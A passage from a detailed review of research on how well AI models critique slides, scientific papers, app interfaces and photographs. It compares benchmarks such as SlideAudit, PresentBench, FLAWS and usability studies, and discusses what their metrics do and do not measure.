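GPT-4o's score of 0.655 is another reason to suspect the second method. A typical annotator would score about 0.61 by the usual method, according to the rough calculation in the previous section. It would be odd for GPT-4o to score higher than that on such noisy labels, especially when the researchers had told it almost never to report one of the 19 categories.

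The choice of method matters a great deal for how we read the results:

| | Usual method | If the scores average "present" and "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Best setup, 200 slides: share of reports that match a label | 67% | about 43% |
| Best setup, 200 slides: share of labelled flaws found | 65% | about 36% |
| Best setup, all slides: share of reports that match a label | 58% | about 22% |
| Best setup, all slides: share of labelled flaws found | 58% | about 21% |
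| Typical annotator's F1 on the same scale | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The figures in the last column are estimates that assume every category is equally common. The paper's description of macro F1 fits two ways of calculating it. If the paper used the usual method, the best setup was close to a typical annotator. If it used the other, the best setup was far behind and missed about four of every five labelled flaws in the full collection.

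The comparisons between prompts are less affected, since a higher score is better on either method. But if the second method is right, scores near 0.47 are what a critic would get by flagging nothing, and the 0.331 for the list of 70 statements is worse, about what a critic would get by flagging 70% of the categories at random.

### Locating the flaws

The researchers also compared the best setup's boxes with the annotators' boxes for the flaws that the setup correctly identified. The average IoU was 0.248, which is equivalent to two boxes of the same size sharing about 40% of their area. The best earlier result on app screens that Zhang and colleagues cite is similar, at 0.222.

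This is poor considering that the researchers had drawn boxes around the slide's elements and given GPT-4o their coordinates. For many flaws, it could have copied the position of the right element. However, the average could come from a mix of good boxes and complete misses.

### Thesis presentations

No one appears to have published a rerun of SlideAudit's test with models from 2026. Kang, Bao and Goswami (2025) built a different test of whether models can identify the elements of a slide, cope with controlled changes to it and restore the order of a shuffled presentation. More recent evidence about critique comes from projects that collected their own labels.

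*SlideGuard* (Butakov, Khodorchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reviews slides for master's students in AI before they defend a thesis or project. The researchers collected 150 student presentations, averaging 12 slides each. At least three of five associate professors commented on each presentation in their own words. The researchers combined the comments, so a flaw counted even if only one professor mentioned it. They report that the professors never contradicted each other but often noticed different things. A majority vote, like the one in SlideAudit, would have discarded many of those points.

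The tool checks one criterion at a time. To check a title, for example, the model reads it, separately works out the slide's main idea, compares the two and suggests a new title if they differ. To prevent false alarms, each prompt lists things that are not problems, such as a numbered list instead of bullet points.

Butakov and colleagues tested the tool on 30 presentations that they had not used to develop the criteria. They measured the share of the professors' comments that the tool matched when it ran on either GPT-4o or a version of Qwen2.5-VL that a university can run on its own computers.

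| Criterion | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete structure | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Spelling | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unexplained abbreviations | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Color and fonts | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Storytelling | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Title slide | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Links for facts | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Title matches content | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Visual arrangement | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Graphics match content | 61.5% | 47.8% |
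| Research quality | 45.0% | 38.5% |
| Average | 80.7% | 73.7% |

The tool did best on criteria that specify fairly precisely what to look for, such as a missing section or an unexplained abbreviation. It did worst on research quality, which covers whether the slides offer evidence of, for example, a novel contribution and a consistent method. The model judged research quality from written descriptions that another step of the tool had produced from the slide images, so any detail missing from a description was lost. Visual arrangement, the criterion closest to SlideAudit's layout flaws, ranked in the lower half.

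These percentages measure only recall, and Butakov and colleagues leave precision for future work. They also did not compare the tool with a simple request to find flaws, so it is unclear how much the professors' criteria helped. Still, GPT-4o's average is well above its recall of 0.50 to 0.65 in SlideAudit's 200-slide test. Detailed criteria may be part of the reason, but the flaw types and scoring method also differed.

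### Simple layout flaws and newer models

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) test newer models more directly in *AeSlides*. They wanted to train a language model to produce better slide layouts, and needed a reliable way to detect bad ones. Six annotators with experience of slide design labelled 2,068 AI-generated slides for 21 kinds of flaw. This took about 300 hours, or almost nine minutes a slide, compared with at most a minute and a half in SlideAudit.

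The annotators found unsuitable images on 80.8% of the slides, a distorted aspect ratio on 56.0%, too much empty space on 46.5% and low contrast on only 1.4%. The models had written the slides as web pages, which can grow taller as they fill up, so many slides no longer had the standard 16:9 shape. SlideAudit has no category for distorted aspect ratios.

Pan and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5 to score slides from 0 to 5 on four layout flaws. They also wrote software that detects the same flaws with fixed rules. It measures the slide's width and height, looks for large areas where the pixels barely vary, checks whether the boxes of different elements overlap, and calculates how far the visual center of the slide is from its middle. For each method, they chose the cutoff between "flawed" and "fine" using a measure like F1 that gives more weight to recall. The resulting F1 scores were:

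| Method | Distorted aspect ratio | Excessive whitespace | Overlapping elements | Visual imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 did better than chance on three of the four flaws but did much worse on the fourth, aspect ratio. It accepted nearly every slide's shape, even when the slide was almost square and the prompt stated the criterion explicitly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for a yes/no answer did not improve the models' accuracy.

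GPT-5.2's F1 score for aspect ratio was below that of guessing, partly because the model rarely reported the flaw. Pan and colleagues also calculated how often each method gives a randomly chosen flawed slide a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, a measure on which guessing achieves 50%. GPT-5.2 achieved 56% for aspect ratio and 70–77% for the other flaws, while the rules achieved 77–89%. The model could therefore detect all four flaws to some degree, but less reliably than the rules, which use simple measurements.

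Measurements can be very informative if software turns them directly into a verdict, even though adding them to a model's prompt didn't help in SlideAudit. However, the researchers had to refine the rules repeatedly, and the rules cover only four flaws. They can't detect unsuitable images, which were the most common problem in the dataset.

GPT-5.2 was also a poor judge of overall quality. Its scores for the same slides agreed only weakly with people's, with a weighted kappa of about 0.19, while people agreed with one another much more closely. (Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.) GPT-5.2 gave its own slides an average of 4.15 out of 5, the highest it gave any system. People gave those slides 3.08, the lowest average among the eight systems they rated. But the model's averages for all the systems lay between 3.88 and 4.15, so small differences determined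 its ranking.

Pan and colleagues also tried a system in which a model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, reviews each slide and has it revised until it is good enough, for up to ten rounds. In about 70% of cases, the process stopped after one round because the reviewer approved the slides, although they still had evident layout problems. People rated slides from this process 3.11 on average, compared with 3.31 for slides that the same writing model produced without review.

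### Yes/no checklists for whole presentations

Breaking a judgement into small questions may make it more reliable. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on presentations that AI systems had made from papers, textbooks, financial reports and other documents. Experts prepared 238 tasks, each with a checklist of yes/no questions (54.1 on average). Some questions apply to any presentation, such as whether text overlaps with other elements. Others are specific to the task, such as whether the slides correctly state a particular result from the source. Gemini 3 Flash judged the presentations, answering each question in a separate call.

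To see whether the resulting scores agree with human judgement, the researchers asked annotators to rank five presentations for each of 24 tasks. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With five presentations, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

| Method | Correlation with people's rankings |
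|---|---|
| Asking a model to rank the five presentations | 0.258 |
| PPTEval, which scores presentations from 1 to 5 on general criteria | 0.303 |
| PresentBench checklists | 0.532 |
| Agreement between people | 0.664 |

The checklists came much closer to human agreement than either of the simpler methods. This may be partly because each question is easier to answer than "which presentation is best?", and because individual mistakes can cancel out across more than 50 answers. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from the benefit of having experts write questions for each task, and 24 tasks is a small sample.

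The annotators' limited time also affected the result. They typically spent about three minutes ranking five presentations, while the source documents averaged 34 pages, so they could see a messy layout at once but had little chance of catching an invented number. The correlation fell to 0.453 when Chen and colleagues removed the questions about visual design, and rose to 0.673, slightly above the agreement between people, when they removed the checks for unsupported claims. Leaving those checks out would improve the judge's agreement with these rankings but make it less useful to anyone who has to rely on the presentation.

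A good correlation also doesn't guarantee that the individual answers are right. If the judge wrongly fails every presentation on the same ten questions, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The best system, Google's NotebookLM, scored 62.5 out of 100 overall, and Gamma, another commercial product, scored 22.6 for visual design. Those scores could reflect bad slides, an overly strict judge or both, and we can't tell which from the rankings.

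## Tests with flaws planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid disputes over whether a flaw exists by damaging a sound piece of work themselves. A judge should then score the damaged version lower than the original, and a critic should name the damage. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a test of models that evaluate captions and generated images, includes changes as small as replacing "a dalmatian" with "a labrador". Researchers can also vary the severity to find out how bad a flaw has to be before a model reacts. SlideAudit also used a script to alter slides, but its answer key consisted of the flaws annotators noticed rather than the changes the script made.

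A companion test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding faint noise to an image, and checks that the verdict stays the same. Without this test, a judge that marks down any altered image would appear good at spotting flaws.

### Damaging slides by degrees

Kang, Bao and Goswami (2025) applied this method to slides in *VLM-SlideEval*. The researchers, who work on PowerPoint at Microsoft, rebuilt slides from 100 public presentations in a simplified format and picked 234 that converted well and had at least three pieces of text. They then damaged the geometry, text or style of each slide at severities from 0 (unchanged) to 1, in steps of 0.1.

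Geometry damage moves and resizes the boxes. Text damage adds typos, from about 4% of characters at severity 0.1 to 25% at severity 1, and sometimes deletes a text box or inserts an irrelevant one. Style damage changes fonts, sizes and colors, and can fade text toward the background.

Take geometry damage at severity 0.5, on a slide 960 pixels wide. For each box, the software draws a random sideways shift from a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of

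(0.04 + 0.16 × 0.5) × 960 = 115 pixels

It also shifts the box up or down and stretches or shrinks it. A title that lined up with the text below it might now start 115 pixels to the right and run into a chart. Kang and colleagues call a judge perfectly calibrated if the damage implied by its score equals the severity. At a severity of 0.5, the score on a scale from 1 to 5 should therefore be 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3. The shifts and stretches below are each one standard deviation in size.

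| Severity | Sideways shift | Stretch in width | Ideal layout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 5 |
| 0.1 | 54 pixels | 19% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 115 pixels | 48% | 3 |
| 1 | 192 pixels | 95% | 1 |

We can reasonably expect the layout score not to rise as severity increases, but there is no strong reason to think a slide at severity 0.5 is exactly half as bad as one at severity 1. Even a good judge may sometimes give a higher score at a higher severity, because the software draws new random shifts at every severity, so the higher-severity slide sometimes looks better. A given box has a 46% chance of moving less far sideways at severity 0.6 than at 0.5, though this partly averages out over several boxes.

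A sound judge should also give the same spelling score when only the colors change. *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark for slides that teach languages, damages ten good presentations in four ways to check whether each score responds to the kind of damage it is meant to measure. One version teaches a rule incorrectly but is fluent and looks fine.

### What the slide judges noticed

Kang and colleagues tested OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort. Each model saw an image of the slide with criteria for one dimension, such as alignment and spacing for layout. It acted as a judge rather than a critic, giving only a single score from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100.

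When severity rose by one step, perceived damage stayed the same or increased about 95% of the time on the 5-point scale and 80% on the 100-point scale, but a judge that gave every slide the same score would reach 100%. The average gap between perceived damage and severity was 0.34, worse than the 0.27 a judge would get by always choosing the middle score. Neither measure is good evidence that the models noticed the damage.

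The correlation between severity and perceived damage is more informative, since a judge that always gives the same score gets no credit for it. For text, GPT-5's correlation was about 0.51 on the 5-point scale and 0.75 on the 100-point scale. It evidently detected much of the damage, but the 5-point scale was too coarse to record it. For geometry and style, the finer scale did not materially improve the correlation for any of the models, and scores moved in the wrong direction more often, partly because a finer scale produces fewer ties.

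The models also agreed much less about text than about layout. When they scored slides with similar amounts of geometry damage, the pair that agreed least, GPT-4o and o3, still had a correlation of 0.78. For text, the highest correlation was only 0.55, between GPT-5's two levels of reasoning effort. Swapping one judge for another could therefore produce quite different verdicts on the same text.

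### Exact positions and slide order

In a separate test, the models had to list every element on a slide with its position, text and style. GPT-4.1 returned a usable list for over 90% of slides with up to eight elements, but only 33% of slides with 17 to 32. The o3 and GPT-5 models almost always returned a usable list. Across all slides, F1 for finding the elements ranged from 0.44 for GPT-4o to 0.72 for o3 and GPT-5.

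Positions were imprecise even for the elements the models detected. The average IoU was between 0.35 and 0.45. The center of a predicted box was typically off by 4% of the slide's diagonal, or about 44 pixels, and by 9% for GPT-4o. That is nearly as large as the typical sideways shift at severity 0.1. A model may still detect that a title is out of line without accurate coordinates, but its estimate of how far to move the title would be unreliable.

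Kang and colleagues also shuffled the slides of each presentation and asked the models to restore the order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one, was between 0.04 and 0.12. At 0.12, a model puts 56% of slide pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Some presentations may have no obvious order, and the researchers report no human score. Still, results this close to chance are a reason not to rely on these models for comments about how a presentation flows.

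### Errors planted in scientific papers

Tests with scientific papers are closer to real critique because the model has to point to the error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 altered versions of papers accepted by a machine learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine a claim while keeping the text plausible. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that seemed too easy and searched the altered paper for the others. The researchers threw out every error it found, after which 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. People checked 118 of the final errors and considered 110 valid.

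The models under test read the altered paper and returned up to ten excerpts, with the most serious suspected error first. Xi and colleagues counted a hit if any excerpt matched a passage affected by the planted error, according to either word overlap or a language model. This scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. The researchers did not score explanations, so a model could get a hit by quoting the right passage for the wrong reason.

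| Model | Hit in first excerpt | Hit in first three | Hit in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek usually returned nine excerpts, while the others returned four or five. Much of their lead in the last column therefore comes from making more guesses.

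Detection rates are higher in tests from 2026. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Among numerical errors, for example, a subtle one was a small mismatch between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. Each altered copy had up to four errors, and three language models voted on whether a review had caught each one. The researchers compared these votes with a person's on only one paper.

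Skepthical, the researchers' own system, caught the most errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most in machine learning (81.1%). Systems generally caught severe errors more often than subtle ones, but the strongest still caught 57–73% of the subtle ones. Given the same one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 11.9%.

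In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to find. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The coding agent Claude Code could also have retrieved the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

The errors were different, so we can't conclude from these results that critics improved from 39% to 81% in a year. Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that a strong model could find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) replaced his first set of errors with a harder one because the models caught the first so easily. The best system caught 71 out of 100 in the harder set. A detection rate therefore partly reflects how hard the researchers chose to make the test, so it is more meaningful to compare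 critics on the same errors.

Detection also depends on the task. In *ProReviewer* (2026), models wrote general reviews of papers with one planted error each, and an error counted as detected only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best detection rate was 27%. Some errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in the final review that a user would read.

Different models also miss different errors. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested papers from eight fields. The best single model detected 71.6% of the errors, and six models combined detected 83.3%. But combining critics also means dealing with all of their false alarms.

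### Changes that should make no difference

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Software and language models judged which complaints were false. The software that checked the mathematics was part of Skepthical, one of the systems tested, which may have favored Skepthical.

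Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, tested harmless changes more directly. They showed vision-language models pictures from a simple grid game and asked whether the player had completed a task, such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They varied the order of the pictures, their visual style, the wording of the question, and whether the pictures were separate or combined into one image. None of this changes what happened in the game, so a sound judge should keep the same verdict. The researchers also made small changes to the game itself, such as moving the goal, so that the same moves now failed and a sound judge should reverse its verdict.

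On average, the ten models gave the same verdict for both layouts only 68% of the time. GPT-4o recognized 5 of 18 successful games from the combined image and 14 of 18 from separate images. GPT-5.4 was more consistent, but it recognized only one of the 18 in either layout. A judge that nearly always answers "failed" is very consistent, so a test of harmless changes needs to be paired with a test of changes that should alter the verdict.

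In a larger test of 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 also saw an example of a successful game. It accepted the success and rejected the matching failure in 32% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 9%. Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading the pictures. On another set of 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's result rose from 47% to 77% when it received a description of the game's state instead of the pictures.

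The evidence about layout is weaker than GPT-4o's result suggests. The two layouts also differed in wording and test conditions, and the average differences between them were not statistically significant. None of the 180 comparisons for picture order, noise and style was significant after correction for multiple testing. The games are also very different from slides, so slide judges may not be equally unstable.

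### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be cruder than the ones people make. Even at severity 0.1, the geometry damage to slides typically shifts a box by more than 5% of the slide's width. A model that notices this might still miss a text box someone placed ten pixels out of line. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, as with many of the bugs people inserted into code to train CriticGPT.

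The detection rate also depends on the mix of flaws. Litvak chose errors evenly across his categories, although some are surely more common in real papers. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If real papers often leave out such information, a detection rate of 71% would be too high.

Planting flaws can also leave clues. *EditPPT* (2026) planted defects in slides from 2,251 public presentations to train a model that checks edited slides. The model also sees a list of repairs. If only clean slides had come with repairs, it could have learned to answer from the list without looking at the slide. The training data therefore included clean and defective slides, both with and without repairs.

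Finally, the original work may have flaws of its own. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught Litvak's 71 errors. If it needed one comment per error, the other 441 were about something else. Some may be made up, and users of a public review tool that Nguyen and colleagues studied complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicks. Others may be real errors that the papers' authors and reviewers missed. If we count all 441 as false alarms, precision is 14%. Litvak did not measure precision because an expert would have to check each comment.

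## Model critiques compared with experts' own critiques

Researchers can ask experts and a model to review the same work and then compare what they found. This method uses naturally occurring flaws rather than planted ones, so the researchers have to build an answer key from the reviews by deciding which complaints are real and which describe the same flaw.

### Heuristic evaluation

Usability specialists review interfaces with a method called heuristic evaluation, which Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced in 1990. The reviewer checks an interface against a short list of principles, usually Nielsen's ten, and notes every violation. One principle is that a system should keep users informed about what is happening, so a sign-up process that doesn't show how many steps remain violates it. Others concern familiar language, ways to undo an action, consistency, error prevention and uncluttered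 design. The reviewer also rates each problem's severity from 0 (not a usability problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that must be fixed before release).

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) cites an early study in which individual reviewers found 20–50% of the problems and five reviewers together found 55–90%. A model could therefore be right about a problem that the experts didn't report.

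### Two studies with opposite verdicts

Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two mobile apps, one for finding a rental home and one for learning a language. They gave the model screenshots of a user working through four tasks in each app and asked for at least two problems per heuristic. They also hired ten freelance designers, five for each app, most of whom had done several heuristic evaluations before. Each designer worked alone for $30.

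The researchers made a master list by pooling the issues found by GPT-4, the designers and five trained research assistants. They merged duplicates, agreed on a severity for each issue and removed those they rated 0. This left 133 issues for the rental app and 113 for the language app. GPT-4 had found 73% of the issues in the rental app and 77% in the language app, compared with 57% and 63% for the five designers together. An individual designer found 17–18% on average.

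*Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favorable results. For an earlier study, three usability specialists had together inspected a web platform with maps and charts about mining and listed 66 issues. The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of the platform, one at a time, and it reported 111 issues, or 68 after they merged repeats. They rejected 27 of the 68 as false positives and accepted 41. Of the accepted issues, 14 matched the specialists' list, which is 21.2% of the issues the specialists had found, and the other 27 were new.

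The paper gives a false positive rate of 24.3%, or 27 of all 111 reports, including repeats. Those 27 false positives are 39.7% of the 68 distinct reports.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from the list each used to score the model. Zhong and colleagues included GPT-4's own findings in the master list, while Guerino and colleagues scored GPT-4o against the experts' list alone. The published counts are detailed enough to score both studies either way.

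| | GPT-4, rental app | GPT-4, language app | GPT-4o, mining platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' issues that the model also found | at least 53% | at least 63% | 21% |
| Model's share of the pooled list | 73% | 77% | 44% |
| Experts' share of the pooled list | 57% | 63% | 71% |
| Share of the model's distinct reports that researchers accepted | 69% | 63% | 60% |

The GPT-4 figures in the first row are minimums. On the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 real issues and the designers found 76. These add up to 173, but the list has only 133 entries, so GPT-4 must also have found at least 40 of the designers' issues.

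Pooling doubles GPT-4o's share, but the specialists still do better, so the scoring explains only part of the difference. GPT-4 also had a quota and made about 140 distinct reports per app, twice as many as GPT-4o made on the whole platform. GPT-4 saw the screens in order and knew what the user was trying to do. The specialists could presumably click through the live platform, while GPT-4o saw only still images.

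The two studies agree much more closely on precision. Researchers rejected between 31% and 40% of the models' distinct reports, while Zhong and colleagues rejected only 9 of the 156 issues the designers reported. GPT-4 and the five designers have the same F1 score for the rental app (0.71), but the designers score higher for the language app (0.76 to 0.69). GPT-4 found more issues because it reported more, and someone would have to sort through about 95 non-issues to benefit from that.

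These figures depend on the researchers' judgement about which reported problems were real. Some rejections are beyond dispute, as when GPT-4 criticized the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it were part of the rental app. Nine of GPT-4o's 27 false positives were claims that a screenshot cannot support. One was that nothing happens when the user hovers over a button, but the researchers tried the platform and found that it did respond. But 15 of the 27 were complaints that the researchers disagreed with, such as that a chart's legend was too small. They also accepted a report called "Lack of action confirmation" and rejected one called "Lack of confirmation of actions". The two may concern different parts of the platform, but another team could easily have accepted or rejected different reports.

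Deciding whether a model's critique matches an expert's also takes judgement. Guerino and colleagues counted 14 matches, but a stricter reader would have counted fewer. For example, they matched GPT-4o's complaint about a dense, disorganized side menu with the specialists' remark that the filters by region made no sense.

A pooled list also favors the critics who contributed to it. Zhong and colleagues later ran Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same apps. The two models reported 43 issues that weren't on the list, and the researchers judged all of them to be non-issues. The list may have been complete, or the researchers may have become less willing to add issues once they had settled on it. They don't report blinding the severity raters to which issues came from a model.

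The models also missed similar kinds of problems across the studies. GPT-4 found 80% of the visual design problems in the two apps, twice the designers' share. But it found only 6 of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, while the designers found 11. In one such problem, an app called the same thing a course, a lesson and a session in different places. GPT-4o likewise reported more problems with visual design and unfamiliar language than the specialists did, but far fewer with user control and efficiency. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be better at finding problems that involve several screens.

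### Consistency and plausibility

A model may not give the same verdict twice. Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o evaluate 30 open-source websites, each in three separate sessions. It read the source code without seeing the page and gave one verdict and one severity rating for each of the ten heuristics. Any two sessions agreed on whether there was a problem 84% of the time, but on the exact severity only 56%.

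The 84% agreement overstates GPT-4o's consistency. GPT-4o reported a problem in about 81% of its verdicts, so chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for the presence of a problem, and weighted kappa was 0.63 for severity. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent about presence than severity only when measured by exact matches. Two sessions also counted as agreeing when they described different problems under the same heuristic. Platt and colleagues had no expert check the verdicts, and they note that consistency doesn't imply correctness.

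Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, addressed one weakness of screenshots by giving screen recordings of someone carrying out 12 tasks in two applications to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model looked for violations of one heuristic at a time and recommended an improvement for each one it found. The system then merged similar issues and had the model rank them by severity.

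After watching the recording, each of 95 software engineers reviewed the top three issues for a task. On a scale from 1 to 5, the engineers gave the issues an average plausibility rating of 4.04 and the recommendations 4.10. They considered 74% of the recommendations complete. In a third of cases, they said they would not have noticed the issue on their own.

These ratings are encouraging, but they measure whether the output convinces people who are not usability specialists. The engineers rated their own experience of usability evaluation at 2.8 out of 5. One objected that the model had reported missing error handling when the recording showed only a correctly entered code. GPT-4o made the same kind of unsupported inference from screenshots. The 285 ratings cover at most 36 different recommendations, and the engineers did not see the lower-ranked ones, which were presumably weaker.

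### How models and people critique photographs

Critiques of photographs are harder to check, because two good critics can recommend different changes without either being wrong. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. For each photograph, they kept the three critiques that other users had rated highest. The writers were not necessarily professionals. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 and eight open-weight models each critique every photograph three times, with the photographer's title and description as context.

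The models' critiques were much longer than the human ones, which averaged 54 words. When the prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, the models averaged between 101 and 151, and without a limit two of the largest wrote about 380.

They were also less selective. The researchers used keyword lists to detect which of seven aspects each critique mentioned. The last column below shows results for a large model told to write only 30 to 60 words.

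| Aspect | People (54 words) | GPT-5.5 (116 words) | Qwen3.5-397B (48 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| Subject | 36% | 82% | 54% |
| Technique | 34% | 63% | 55% |
| Lighting | 23% | 78% | 56% |
| Color | 22% | 69% | 49% |
| Exposure | 11% | 36% | 20% |
| Mood | 11% | 64% | 58% |
| Average number of aspects | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

Qwen3.5's critiques mentioned twice as many aspects of a photo as people's did, in slightly fewer words. The real gap is probably smaller, because the keyword lists used to count aspects miss more in short, informal human critiques. Still, a photographer who gets comments on nearly everything has to work out what matters most, which a person has already done for them by writing two sentences about a distracting background.

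The three critiques each model wrote of a photograph were also more repetitive than the three human critiques. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human critiques came from three different people. Asking a model for all three critiques in a single response reduced the repetition. A user who wants a range of opinions might get more variety by asking several models, although Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test this.

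Smaller models tended to stay positive and describe likely flaws as deliberate choices. The largest models were better at naming the defect and answering the photographer's question.

### What similarity scores measure

Researchers often score free-text critiques by their similarity to one written by a human. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and calculates precision and recall from its length. Suppose a photograph has a tilted horizon and a distracting lamp near its right edge, and the human critic wrote "Crop the right side to remove the lamp".

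| Model's critique | Is it correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Crop the left side to remove the lamp" | No, the lamp is on the right | 0.875 |
| "That bright light near the edge distracts me" | Yes, it names the same flaw | 0.125 |
| "Your horizon is tilted" | Yes, but the human didn't mention it | 0 |

The first critique is wrong, but it shares seven of its eight words with the human one and gets by far the best score. Other metrics compare meaning instead of wording. A sentence embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings should raise the second critique's score, but not the third's, because the third makes a different point. These metrics don't use the photograph, so they can't detect that the first critique names the wrong side.

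Ghiasvand and colleagues compared each model critique with all three human critiques of the same photograph and kept the highest similarity score. As a baseline, they also compared the human critiques of each photograph with one another. Measured by sentence embeddings, GPT-5.5's critiques were more similar to the human critiques (0.649) than the human critiques were to one another (0.514). Measured by ROUGE-L, they were slightly less similar (0.143 versus 0.147).

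The researchers then repeated the test on 500 posts, keeping the title and description but using the wrong photograph or none at all. GPT-5.5's sentence-embedding similarity fell from 0.651 to 0.541 with the wrong photograph and to 0.579 without one. Both scores are above the 0.514 for people who had seen the right photograph. A critic can evidently earn most of a good score by reading the description and writing in the usual style of photo critiques. One small model, LLaVA-1.6, scored slightly higher without the photograph than with it. Seeing the photograph helped the strongest models most, so their critiques depended partly on what it showed.

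Critique length also affects scores. On BERTScore, which matches individual words by their meaning in context, Gemma 4 rose from 0.103 to 0.175 when the researchers asked for critiques of 20–45 words instead of 50–150. Its score went from below the human baseline of 0.114 to well above it, although nothing suggests that the shorter critiques were more accurate.

### Rating critiques directly

Ghiasvand and colleagues instead used four models as judges. Each judge compared a human critique with a model critique and chose the one that would be more useful to the photographer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's critique, for three of the six critics they tested.

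| Critic | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

Whether the small model's critiques are preferred to the human ones depends almost entirely on the judge. All four judges preferred GPT-5.5's critiques, and they still did so in 75–93% of pairs when it was limited to 30–60 words. They also rated the content of its critiques as closer to "mostly different" from the human ones than to "mostly similar". If the judges are right, a critique can differ from a person's because it is better. But no photographer took part in this comparison. Two people rated how similar the critiques were, and only the judges rated how useful they were.

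In *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of critique quality. Two people rated critiques by five models on 100 cases involving photographs, paintings and virtual images such as game scenes. They considered whether each critique was specific, useful and based on what the image showed. Claude Opus 5 rated the same critiques. The researchers also measured how similar the models' critiques were to reference critiques on 6,000 cases. Models had written those references, so the similarity scores don't measure how closely a critique resembles one written by a person.

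| Critic | ROUGE-L | Sentence embedding | People's rating | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.250 | 0.848 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.210 | 0.818 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.271 | 0.826 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.297 | 0.787 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 0.280 | 0.818 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

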